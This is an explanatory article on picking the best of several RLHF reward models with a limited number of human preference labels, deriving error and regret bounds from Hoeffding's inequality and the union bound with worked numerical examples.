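# Choosing among candidate reward models with a fixed budget of human labels: error bounds from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

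## What is being chosen, and what do the human labels measure?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's output a number meant to predict how much people would prefer that output. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the language model, called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use a reward model for the scoring because a training run produces far more answers than they could pay people to read.

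A developer often has several reward models to choose from and only a limited number of human judgements to compare them with. The obvious approach is to keep the model that agrees with the judgements most often. Chance can put a worse model ahead, but two standard results from probability theory, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, limit how likely that is. The usefulness of this limit depends on what is averaged to compute each model's agreement rate.

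### How comparisons train and test a reward model

Each label is one person's judgement of which of two answers to a prompt is better. Asking for a choice has a practical advantage over asking for grades. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which annotators could agree more with one another when they compared systems than when they rated each system alone.

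To train a reward model on labels, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives the two answers scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

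Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, gives the penalty for each label as $\log(1+e^{r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}})$. The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one.

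Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding ten to every score does not change the result. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measure. A developer choosing between two reward models therefore needs to compare how each one orders pairs of answers, not how high its scores are.

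The usual test takes labelled pairs held out from training and checks whether the reward model ranks the two answers in each pair in the same order as the person did. The agreement score for a pair is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they don't, and the mean of these scores is the agreement rate. Random guessing would average 0.5. Most papers call the agreement rate "accuracy", and it is still the standard measure. For example, *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal text, uses it as its primary metric. Some of the reward models in that benchmark prompt a language model to write a verdict, which can depend on which answer comes first. The evaluation therefore runs these models on each pair twice, with the order swapped, and averages the two results. A single pair can then score 0.5, so it is convenient to allow any score between 0 and 1.

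Agreement is a substitute for the test developers would rather run, which is to train a policy with each reward model and see which policy people prefer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call that test prohibitively expensive. Running it for only nine reward models took them nine training runs and 12,190 human votes. However, a high agreement rate does not always predict a good policy.

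### What a label records

A label records which of two answers a person preferred, not whether that answer was correct or safe. Frick and colleagues tested reward models on 16,038 labelled pairs from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Excluding ties, the trained reward models agreed with the voters on about 57% to 67% of the pairs. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name and results, simply scores longer answers higher, agreed with the voters on 59.8%, ahead of five trained reward models. On pairs where the voter preferred the shorter answer, its agreement was 6.1%.

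These rates are low partly because the labels reflect more than quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ambiguity, fatigue, the wording of the instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values as other influences. Suppose that 70 people in 100 would prefer the first of two answers. No reward model can then agree with a randomly chosen person on that pair more than 70% of the time, on average. The highest possible agreement rate is therefore the average share of people in the majority across all pairs, which falls towards one half as opinion becomes more evenly divided.

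What the labels measure also depends on whose judgement they record. A table in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists some test sets where each label is one person's choice, some where it is a majority vote, and one where it comes from upvote counts on social media. A reward model could do well on one kind and badly on another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling comparisons from many raters does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on how the developer sampled the raters and on the model and loss function that combine their choices.

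An agreement rate therefore depends on both the reward model and the population of comparisons, which includes the prompts, the answers and the people judging them. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model built at LM Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, matched the human winner on 87.5% of mathematics pairs and 71.5% of pairs from a mixed set of expert subjects. A developer has to decide which population the reward model will serve before collecting labels, because the statistics can identify the best candidate only for the population that the labels came from.

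### Why there are many candidates and few labels

It is fairly easy to produce many candidate reward models. Malik and colleagues trained their own, varying the starting language model, the preference data, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The results would have been hard to predict. One data mixture helped most with safety and staying on topic, another with factual accuracy, and on mathematics some reward models built on a language model with 7 billion parameters beat others built on models ten times that size. Including reward models they downloaded, they evaluated more than 100. *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark, compares 24. Candidates can also differ in the type of feedback used to train them. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, trains reward models on written human critiques as well as preferences.

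Human labels are harder to get. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) cites the "scarcity and high cost of human annotation" as its starting point, and *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) notes that language models produce plenty of output but few good labels are available to judge it. Even an organisation with many labels can have too few for testing. The LM Arena reward model was trained on over five million human preference pairs, but Li and colleagues had only 120 to 376 pairs per subject to check it with, because they needed pairs that covered the prompts they were using and had a clear human winner.

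### The choice as a statistical problem

A developer has $K$ candidate reward models and $n$ human labels. Each candidate $i$ has a true mean $\mu_i$, its expected score over the whole population of comparisons. Nobody can observe $\mu_i$, but the developer can compute the sample mean $\hat\mu_i$, the average of candidate $i$'s scores on the $n$ labels. The rule under study is to choose the candidate with the highest sample mean.

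Suppose four reward models, A, B, C and D, have true agreement rates of 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and the budget is 4,000 labels. The person choosing does not know these rates, which model is best, or that the rates are evenly spaced. The rates are given only so that an outside observer can work out how the rule performs. Real reward models are often closer together than this. In the table of Frick and colleagues, two of the trained reward models score 62.05% and 62.02%.

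A candidate's gap, $\Delta_i$, is the best true mean minus the candidate's own true mean. Here the gaps are 0 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.15 for D. A selection error occurs when the rule picks any candidate other than the best, and the error probability is the chance of this over repeated draws of the labels. In an unlucky draw, A might match people on 718 of 1,000 labels and B on 724 of another 1,000, with C and D matching on fewer than either. The rule would then choose B, which is a selection error.

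Simple regret measures the size of such an error. It is the gap of the candidate finally chosen, so it is 0.05 if the rule picks B and 0.15 if it picks D. A procedure that chose B one time in ten and A otherwise would have an error probability of 0.10 but an average simple regret of only 0.005. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, prefer simple regret because a right-or-wrong verdict ignores how close the chosen option comes to the best. A developer choosing between the reward models at 62.05% and 62.02% would hardly mind a mistake, but it would count in full towards the error probability.

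How the 4,000 labels turn into scores depends on the situation, and three situations are easy to confuse.

- Each candidate may need labels of its own, for instance when people judge answers that one particular reward model has picked out; an equal split then leaves $m = n/K = 1{,}000$ scores per candidate, and luck with A's labels has no bearing on B's.
- If the reward models are finished and only have to rank pairs, the developer can score all of them on the same 4,000 labels, which gives each candidate four times as many scores but ties their results together, because all four meet the same easy and hard pairs.
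- If the same budget must also pay for training the candidates, every label that goes into training is lost to testing, and the true means themselves change with the division.

Frick et al. and Li et al. both worked with finished reward models and shared labels. The equal split is the simplest to analyse, and the calculation for A to D starts with it.

### Fixed budget and fixed confidence

Statisticians call this task best-arm identification. The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit", a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each option is an arm, and drawing one score from it is a pull. Another research tradition calls the same problem ranking and selection, according to *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification* (2022). In the better-known version of the bandit problem, the gambler tries to limit losses while learning which arms pay best. In best-arm identification,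 only the final choice matters. Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, every patient given the worse treatment counts as a loss. A cosmetics firm comparing face creams can finish its tests before selling anything, so only the product it finally sells matters. Likewise, a label used on a weak reward model uses up budget but does no other harm.

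The task comes in two forms. In the fixed-budget form, the developer has $n$ labels and wants the smallest error probability achievable with them. In the fixed-confidence form, the developer chooses an acceptable error probability, say 0.05, and collects labels until the evidence meets that standard, using as few as possible. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Audibert and colleagues (2010) for the fixed-budget form and Even-Dar and colleagues (2006) for the fixed-confidence form.

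Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues simulated a fixed-confidence comparison with human labels. Workers compared texts from two systems until a Hoeffding bound put one system ahead with probability 0.999. In the easiest setting, where their parameters imply that workers favoured the better system about 61% of the time, this took 338 labels on average, with a different worker for each pair. In the hardest, where the implied rate was about 53%, it took 4,491. A developer with 4,000 labels could have run out before the hardest comparison ended. They could not have known this beforehand, because the number of labels needed depends on how often workers favour the better system, which the labels are meant to measure.

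The developer choosing among A, B, C and D has a fixed budget. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) also treats the choice among language models under a limited evaluation budget as a fixed-budget problem. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, reaching a given error probability takes no more samples with a fixed budget than with fixed confidence. But a fixed-budget procedure only has to pick a winner when the labels run out, not certify that the winner is the best, so any assurance about the error probability has to be calculated separately.

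## If the labels are split equally, how likely is the wrong candidate to win?

An equal split of 4,000 labels gives A, B, C and D 1,000 labels each. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the chance that the rule then picks a candidate other than A is at most 0.082. The actual chance is closer to 0.006. The bound is loose because it relies on very weak assumptions about the scores, so a developer who uses it to plan a budget will buy more labels than the comparison needs.

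### How far one sample mean can stray

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published his inequality in 1963. Suppose a candidate has $m$ independent scores, each between 0 and 1, with true mean $\mu$ and sample mean $\hat\mu$. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$P(\hat\mu - \mu \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

The same limit applies to the chance that a sample mean falls short by $\varepsilon$ or more. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, adds the two one-sided limits to get $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ for a deviation in either direction.

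In the unlucky draw from the previous section, A matched people on 718 of its 1,000 labels, so its sample mean was 0.032 below its true mean of 0.75. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a shortfall at least that large is at most $e^{-2 \times 1000 \times 0.032^2} = 0.129$. Under a normal approximation, which treats the sample mean as following a bell curve, the probability is about 0.01. Doubling the number of labels squares the Hoeffding bound, so with 2,000 labels it would drop to 0.017. The bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance, would only halve.

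The inequality has few conditions, but each can fail in practice. The scores must lie in a range that the developer knows in advance. Agreement scores do, including the half points that some evaluations award. A reward model's raw scores have no fixed range, so the inequality would not cover their average without further assumptions. The developer must also fix $m$ beforehand. Someone who checks the average after every label and stops at a favourable moment has many chances to be misled by a random fluctuation, and the inequality bounds the probability of error for only one check. The stopping rule of Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues checks the bound repeatedly as labels arrive, with the same error allowance each time, so Hoeffding's inequality supports their figure of 0.999 for any single check but not for the whole sequence.

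The bound also requires the scores to be independent. If a developer copied one person's judgement 1,000 times, the sample mean would be 0 or 1, regardless of $m$. Hoeffding's paper covers some milder kinds of dependence. The inequality still holds for items drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool, such as a log of past comparisons, when the target is the pool's average. It also extends to an average that splits into smaller averages, each over independent scores, as *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) explains in its account of the proof. For example, if a developer takes two labelled pairs from each of 500 independent prompts, the 1,000 scores give the same guarantee as 500 independent scores.

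### Why the inequality holds

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, a much cruder result. If a quantity $X$ is never negative, then $P(X \ge a) \le E[X]/a$ for any positive $a$, where $E[X]$ is the expected value of $X$. For example, at most a tenth of a population can earn ten times the average income or more, because otherwise their earnings alone would exceed the whole population's total.

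Markov's inequality gives a weak bound when applied directly to a sum of scores. Seldin applies it to the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The expected number is 5, so the chance of 8 or more heads is at most 5/8. The exact chance is about 0.055.

Hoeffding's proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the sum instead. Let $S$ be the sum of the $m$ scores and let $t = m\varepsilon$. For any positive number $\lambda$, the sum exceeds its expected value by $t$ exactly when $e^{\lambda(S-E[S])}$ reaches $e^{\lambda t}$, so

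$$P(S - E[S] \ge t) \le e^{-\lambda t}\, E\!\left[e^{\lambda(S-E[S])}\right].$$

The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor for each score. Because the scores are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. Seldin stresses that the proof fails without this step, and that the average of dependent scores can fail to converge to its expected value.

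Each factor now needs a limit of its own, which Hoeffding's lemma supplies. For any random quantity $X$ between $a$ and $b$,

$$E\!\left[e^{\lambda(X-E[X])}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2(b-a)^2/8}.$$

To prove the lemma, we use the fact that the exponential curve bends upwards, so between $a$ and $b$ it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. Replacing the curve with the line can only raise the expected value, and gives the same result as a variable with the same mean that takes only the values $a$ and $b$. The logarithm of this result, as a function of $u = \lambda(b-a)$, has value zero and slope zero at $u=0$. Its second derivative has the form $q(1-q)$ for some $q$ between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, the logarithm is therefore at most $u^2/8$.

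For scores between 0 and 1, multiplying the $m$ factors gives the bound $e^{m\lambda^2/8-\lambda t}$. It holds for every positive $\lambda$ and is smallest at $\lambda = 4t/m$, where the exponent is $-2t^2/m = -2m\varepsilon^2$. This $\lambda$ depends only on $m$ and $t$, so we can choose it without looking at the labels. For the ten coin tosses, the bound is 0.165, which is three times the exact chance but much better than 5/8.

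When the terms of a sum have different ranges, of widths $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the same steps lead to the general form

$$P(S - E[S] \ge t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}\right).$$

A comparison of two candidates needs this version.

### From one candidate to several

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a candidate that the developer names before seeing the labels, but not to the winner, which the developer chooses using those same labels. Seldin similarly notes that each prediction rule's average error on held-out data is an unbiased estimate, but the average error of the best-scoring rule is biased because that rule was selected partly by luck. So the argument has to cover every candidate that might win.

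The union bound does this. For any events $E_1, \dots, E_r$,

$$P(\text{at least one of } E_1, \dots, E_r \text{ happens}) \le P(E_1) + \dots + P(E_r).$$

The sum on the right includes every outcome in which at least one of the events happens, and it counts an outcome twice if two of them happen. The two sides are equal when no two of the events can happen together.

The union bound doesn't require the events to be independent, and here they aren't. Each candidate has its own labels, but A's sample mean enters every comparison, so if A's pairs happen to be unusually hard, B, C and D all become more likely to beat it. Adding the probabilities of "B beats A" and "C beats A" still bounds the chance that either happens, but multiplying probabilities as if the two events were independent would be wrong.

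### The bound for an equal split

The derivation follows Proposition 1 of Bubeck and colleagues. We write $*$ for the best candidate and assume that it alone has the highest true mean.

A worse candidate $i$ can win only if its sample mean is at least as high as the best candidate's. Counting every tie as an error, the union bound gives

$$P(\text{selection error}) \le \sum_{i \ne *} P(\hat\mu_i \ge \hat\mu_*).$$

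Now take one worse candidate and look at the difference $\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_*$. Its expected value is $-\Delta_i$, so for candidate $i$ to draw level, the difference must exceed its expected value by at least $\Delta_i$:

$$P(\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_* \ge 0) = P\big((\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_*) - (-\Delta_i) \ge \Delta_i\big).$$

The difference is a sum of $2m$ independent terms, $m$ from each candidate. Each term is a score divided by $m$, with a minus sign for the best candidate's scores, so each has a range of width $1/m$. The squared widths add up to $2m \times 1/m^2 = 2/m$. Putting $t = \Delta_i$ into the general form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

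$$P(\hat\mu_i \ge \hat\mu_*) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\Delta_i^2}{2/m}\right) = e^{-m\Delta_i^2}.$$

Adding up the worse candidates produces the main result:

$$P(\text{selection error}) \le \sum_{i \ne *} e^{-m\Delta_i^2} \le (K-1)\,e^{-m\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ without a subscript is the smallest of the gaps. The last expression treats every worse candidate as if it were as close to the best as the nearest rival. If $n$ does not divide evenly by $K$, Bubeck and colleagues round $m$ down and ignore the few labels left over.

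For the running example, with $m = 1{,}000$, the sum has three terms:

- B, with a gap of 0.05, contributes $e^{-2.5} = 0.082$.
- C, with a gap of 0.10, contributes $e^{-10} = 0.00005$.
- D, with a gap of 0.15, contributes $e^{-22.5}$, less than one in a billion.

Almost all the risk comes from B. The exponent contains the square of the gap, so a candidate twice as far behind contributes the fourth power of the nearer one's term. The simpler form $(K-1)e^{-m\Delta^2}$ gives C and D the same gap as B, which triples the bound to 0.246.

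Proposition 1 bounds simple regret, and the error bound is a step in its proof. Multiplying each term of the error bound by the gap the developer would suffer shows that the average simple regret is at most $\sum \Delta_i e^{-m\Delta_i^2}$, or about 0.0041 in the example. The developer therefore loses less than half a percentage point of agreement on average by choosing among the four this way.

Bubeck and colleagues also give a second regret bound, which they describe as suited to large $K$. It replaces the sum with a single term, the largest gap times $e^{-(1-\eta)^2 m\Delta^2/2}$, where $\eta$ is any number between 0 and 1, and it applies once $m$ reaches $\ln K/(\eta^2\Delta^2)$. When $n$ is a multiple of $K$, this bound never improves on the sum, even with dozens of candidates. Wherever it applies, $K$ is at most $e^{\eta^2 m\Delta^2}$, so the sum is at most the largest gap times $e^{-(1-\eta^2)m\Delta^2}$.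 This is smaller than the single term because $1-\eta^2$ is always larger than $(1-\eta)^2/2$.

### Unequal numbers of labels

A developer may start with more labels for one candidate than for another, perhaps left over from an earlier test. If candidate $i$ has $n_i$ labels and the best candidate has $n_*$, the squared widths add up to $1/n_i + 1/n_*$, and the term for candidate $i$ becomes

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\Delta_i^2}{1/n_i + 1/n_*}\right).$$

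With $n_i = n_* = m$ this reduces to $e^{-m\Delta_i^2}$.

The best candidate's labels count in every term, so a shortage there raises the bound the most. If A had only 400 of the 4,000 labels and the others had 1,200 each, the bound would rise from 0.082 to about 0.226. If D had the 400 instead, the bound would fall to 0.050, since D is too far behind for the shortage to matter. A split of 1,600 each for A and B, 500 for C and 300 for D would lower it to 0.019.

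The reason to split the labels equally is that the developer does not know which candidates deserve more of them. The formula also requires the number of labels for each candidate to be chosen without regard to the scores. Elimination methods move labels towards the leaders as results come in, so they need a different analysis.

### Another bound, and what it costs

Many papers reach a similar guarantee by requiring every sample mean to lie close to its true mean. This is a stronger condition than they need, since comparing each candidate with the best would be enough. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition for a system in which an AI agent stores records of past tasks and uses later results to estimate how useful each record is. It shows that all $N$ estimates lie within $\varepsilon$ of their targets, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if each is based on at least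 $\ln(2N/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ independent results between 0 and 1.

To turn this into a rule for choosing candidates, set $\varepsilon$ to half the smallest gap. If every sample mean is less than $\Delta/2$ from its true mean, the best candidate's is above $\mu_* - \Delta/2$, and every other candidate's is below $\mu_i + \Delta/2$. Since $\mu_*$ exceeds $\mu_i$ by at least $\Delta$, the best candidate wins. The two-sided Hoeffding inequality limits the chance of failure to $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$ for each candidate, and adding up all $K$ of them gives

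$$P(\text{selection error}) \le 2K\,e^{-m\Delta^2/2}.$$

For A to D with 1,000 labels each, the bound is 2.29. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no assurance.

The second bound is weaker mainly because its exponent is half as large as before. If the two sample means move toward each other by the same amount, B's reaches A's only when A's falls by $\Delta/2$ and B's rises by $\Delta/2$. Each event has probability at most $e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$, and because the labels are separate, the probability of both is at most the product, $e^{-m\Delta^2}$. In the second argument, either event alone counts as a failure, even if the other sample mean stays near its true value and A still wins.

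Suppose the developer wants an error probability of at most 0.05 and knows only that the smallest gap is 0.05. With four candidates, the bound $(K-1)e^{-m\Delta^2}$ requires $\ln(60)/0.0025$ labels per candidate, which rounds up to 1,638. The bound $2K e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$ requires $\ln(160)/0.00125$, which rounds up to 4,061. The factor of 2 can be dropped because only underestimating A or overestimating a rival can cause an error, but the bound still requires 3,506 labels per candidate.

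The larger number of labels, 4,061 per candidate, also lets the developer state all four agreement rates to within 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all four are that accurate. The second bound also remains valid when candidates share labels, because its derivation bounds the error in each candidate's sample mean separately. But a developer who has separate labels for each candidate and only wants to pick a winner should use the first bound.

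### Why the real error is smaller

If A and B each get 1,000 labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.082 on the probability that B beats A, while the normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.006. Two steps in Hoeffding's proof account for the difference.

The bound of 0.082 is loose partly because the lemma uses 1/4, the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have. A score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, which reaches 1/4 only when $p$ is one half. A's scores have a variance of 0.1875 and B's 0.21. Putting these values into the same exponential formula would lower 0.082 to about 0.043. This figure only indicates how much the 1/4 limit loosens the bound, because the formula with true variances is not a proven bound, though there are valid bounds that use the variance.

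The larger loss comes from applying Markov's inequality to an exponential. For a bell curve, the probability of landing more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean is roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$ divided by $2.5z$. Hoeffding's method recovers the exponential but leaves out the division by $2.5z$. Here the gap between A and B is about 2.5 standard deviations of the difference in their sample means, and the missing division accounts for most of the step from 0.043 to 0.006. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) reports that the original bounds went unimproved for more than thirty years, until *The missing factor in Hoeffding's inequalities* (Talagrand, 1995) supplied such factors.

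The union bound only slightly overstates the chance of error here, because C and D rarely win. It would overstate it a little more if all three rivals had a true mean of 0.70. The three normal approximations would then add up to 0.018, while the chance that at least one rival beats A would be about 0.017, because a low sample mean for A sometimes puts two rivals ahead of it at once.

Because of these losses, the bounds require many more labels than the normal approximation. By that approximation, roughly 435 labels per candidate would reduce the error probability for A to D to 0.05. The sum over actual gaps requires 1,199, and the bound that uses only the smallest gap requires 1,638. A developer could reasonably plan with the normal approximation and treat the result as an estimate. The approximation is usually accurate at these sample sizes, but it does not give an upper limit on the error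 and is less reliable with few labels or agreement rates close to 0 or 1.

### How the number of candidates changes the budget

Seldin compares this kind of selection to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. A larger group is more likely to include a good archer, but it also includes more poor ones, which makes it more likely that one of them hits the bullseye by luck and is chosen.

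Solving $(K-1)e^{-m\Delta^2} \le \delta$ for $m$ shows what it takes to guard against this:

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{K-1}{\delta}, \qquad n = Km.$$

The table gives the number of labels needed when the smallest gap is 0.05 and the developer accepts an error probability of 0.05. The last column shows the bound $(K-1)e^{-m\Delta^2}$ on the error probability if the total budget stays at 4,000 labels.

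| Candidates ($K$) | Labels per candidate | Total labels | Total under the $2K e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$ bound | Error bound with 4,000 labels in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,199 | 2,398 | 7,012 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 1,638 | 6,552 | 16,244 | 0.246 |
| 16 | 2,282 | 36,512 | 82,720 | above 1 |
| 64 | 2,856 | 182,784 | 401,856 | above 1 |

The number of labels needed per candidate grows as the logarithm of $K$, so going from 4 candidates to 64 raises it by less than 75%. The total grows as $K \log K$, because every new candidate needs a full set of labels, and over the same range it rises almost 28-fold. With a fixed budget, adding candidates therefore leaves fewer labels for each one and creates more chances for a candidate to win by luck.

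These totals assume that every rival is only 0.05 behind the best. Most collections of reward models probably contain some that are much worse, and summing over the actual gaps then lowers the number of labels needed. Suppose that of 64 candidates, one is 0.05 behind the best and the other 62 are 0.10 behind. Then 1,202 labels per candidate are enough, compared with 2,856 in the table and 1,199 for two candidates alone. The 62 weaker candidates add almost nothing to the risk of error, but an equal split still gives them about 97% of the labels. Sharing labels between candidates or dropping the weak ones early would save many of these labels.

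Reducing the error probability takes relatively few extra labels. With four candidates and a gap of 0.05, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the requirement from 1,638 labels per candidate to 2,559. A smaller gap raises the requirement much more. Because $\Delta$ is squared in the formula, halving the gap to 0.025 while keeping the error probability at 0.05 quadruples the requirement, to 6,551 labels per candidate and 26,204 in all.

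The simulations of Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues roughly follow this fourfold rule. They used three levels of difficulty, and the better system's lead over a coin toss halved at each step from easiest to hardest. With one worker per pair, the average number of labels needed grew by a factor of 4.3 at the first step, to 1,440, and by a factor of 3.1 at the second. An exact match would be surprising, because their procedure stops as soon as the evidence looks sufficient, whereas the formula fixes the number of labels in advance.

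They also tested whether several judgements on each pair would help. In the hardest setting, a majority vote of seven workers needed 13,302 labels, almost three times as many as one worker per pair. The votes were more reliable than single judgements, and the procedure needed fewer than half as many pairs, but each pair required seven labels. In the formula, majority voting widened the gap, but not by enough to make up for the smaller $m$. For a developer who pays by the label, this favours buying one judgement on each of many pairs.

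Detecting a very small gap takes an impractical number of labels, however they are arranged. The two nearly tied reward models in Frick and colleagues' table differ by 0.0003. If that were their true gap, the bound would require more than 33 million labels per model to bring the error probability down to 0.05.

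## What can be promised when the gap between candidates is small or unknown?

The bound for an equal split depends on the gaps between the candidates, which the developer does not know. If two candidates nearly tie for first place, the bound is close to or above 1 and gives no useful guarantee. The developer can still get a guarantee that holds whatever the gaps are by bounding how far the chosen candidate falls short of the best, rather than the chance of missing the best. With 1,000 labels for each of four candidates, the chosen candidate is within 0.064 of the best with probability at least 0.95.

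### Near-ties are hard to call and cheap to get wrong

Suppose two candidates have 1,000 labels each, and the better one has a true mean of 0.75. The last two columns of the table use the normal approximation.

| Gap | Bound on the error probability | Approximate error probability | Approximate average simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.48 | 0.0005 |
| 0.010 | 0.905 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
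| 0.015 | 0.799 | 0.22 | 0.0033 |
| 0.020 | 0.670 | 0.15 | 0.0031 |
| 0.050 | 0.082 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |

The average simple regret is the gap multiplied by the error probability. At a gap of 0.001, the choice is little better than chance, but a mistake lowers agreement by only a tenth of a percentage point. At 0.05, a mistake lowers agreement by five percentage points but almost never happens. The average regret is largest at a gap of about 0.015, where it is still only a third of a percentage point.

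No other selection method would remove the difficulty with near-ties. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020) explain why in *Review on Ranking and Selection*. Suppose a procedure with a fixed number of labels found the better of two candidates with probability at least 0.95 at every gap, however small. Its chance of choosing the first candidate changes smoothly with the true means, so if the first candidate's lead shrinks to nothing, that chance must still be at least 0.95 when the two tie. By the same reasoning, the chance of choosing the second candidate must also be at least 0.95 at the tie, but the two chances cannot add up to more than 1.

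### Asking for a candidate close to the best

Bechhofer (1954) proposed a way round this in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*. The experimenter specifies in advance which differences between means matter, then sets the sample size from those differences and the desired probability of a correct ranking. The smallest difference worth detecting, written $\varepsilon$ here, defines the indifference zone. If the best candidate leads all the others by at least $\varepsilon$, the procedure finds it with probability at least $1-\delta$.

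The sample sizes in the previous section already give such a guarantee. With four candidates and 1,638 labels each, the error probability is at most 0.05 whenever the smallest gap is 0.05 or more. The developer can use this guarantee without knowing the actual gap, after deciding that gaps below 0.05 don't matter.

Bechhofer's guarantee lapses when a rival is inside the indifference zone, and a procedure that satisfies it may then choose a candidate much worse than the leaders. Consider a contrived rule that chooses the candidate with the highest sample mean unless the top two sample means are almost equal, in which case it chooses the third. With a clear leader and plenty of labels, the top two are rarely almost equal, so the rule satisfies the guarantee. If two candidates tie for first place, however, the rule will often choose a third that is much worse. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in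 *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, argue that developers of such procedures should instead guarantee a "good selection", meaning a candidate within a given tolerance of the best, whatever the true means are.

Choosing the highest sample mean does meet this stronger standard, and it takes no extra labels. The chosen candidate can be more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best only if some candidate with a gap above $\varepsilon$ has a sample mean at least as high as the best candidate's. For each such candidate the probability is at most $e^{-m\Delta_i^2}$, which is less than $e^{-m\varepsilon^2}$, and there are at most $K-1$ of them. The union bound then gives

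$$P(\text{simple regret} > \varepsilon) \le (K-1)\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is the earlier bound with the unknown gap replaced by a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the developer chooses. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $K=4$ and $m=1{,}000$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(60)/1000} = 0.064$. With 1,638 labels per candidate, the tolerance falls to 0.05.

In an early step in this direction, Fabian (1962) showed in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means* that Bechhofer's conclusion for choosing the largest mean could be strengthened without lowering the probability of a correct decision. Computer scientists later studied the same goal as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) selection. Bubeck, Wang and Viswanathan (2012) trace its history back to Bechhofer in *Multiple Identifications in Multi-Armed Bandits*.

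A tight tolerance still requires many labels. To guarantee a candidate within one percentage point of the best, with four candidates and 95% confidence, the formula requires 40,944 labels per candidate. A developer with 4,000 labels in total has to accept a looser tolerance. Most of the difficulty would remain with a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. With only two candidates and 1,000 labels each, the normal approximation still gives a 22% chance of choosing the worse one when the gap between them is 0.015.

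### Bounding the average loss

The developer may care more about the average loss than about the chance of exceeding some tolerance. Bubeck and colleagues give a bound on average simple regret that does not depend on the gaps. Their proof uses the same limit of $e^{-m\Delta_i^2}$ on the chance that candidate $i$ wins, and divides the candidates at a threshold $\varepsilon$.

Candidates with gaps of at most $\varepsilon$ add at most $\varepsilon$ to the average between them, because their chances of winning sum to at most 1. A candidate with a larger gap adds at most $\Delta_i e^{-m\Delta_i^2}$. As the gap widens, this quantity rises until $\Delta_i = 1/\sqrt{2m}$ and then falls. So if $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/\sqrt{2m}$, each of these candidates adds at most $\varepsilon e^{-m\varepsilon^2}$, and

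$$\text{average simple regret} \le \varepsilon + (K-1)\,\varepsilon\, e^{-m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Now choose $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln K/m}$, which is large enough for any $K \ge 2$. The exponential becomes $1/K$, so the right-hand side is less than $2\varepsilon$. With $m = n/K$, this is $2\sqrt{K\ln K/n}$. Bubeck and colleagues state the result as

$$\text{average simple regret} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{n+K}}.$$

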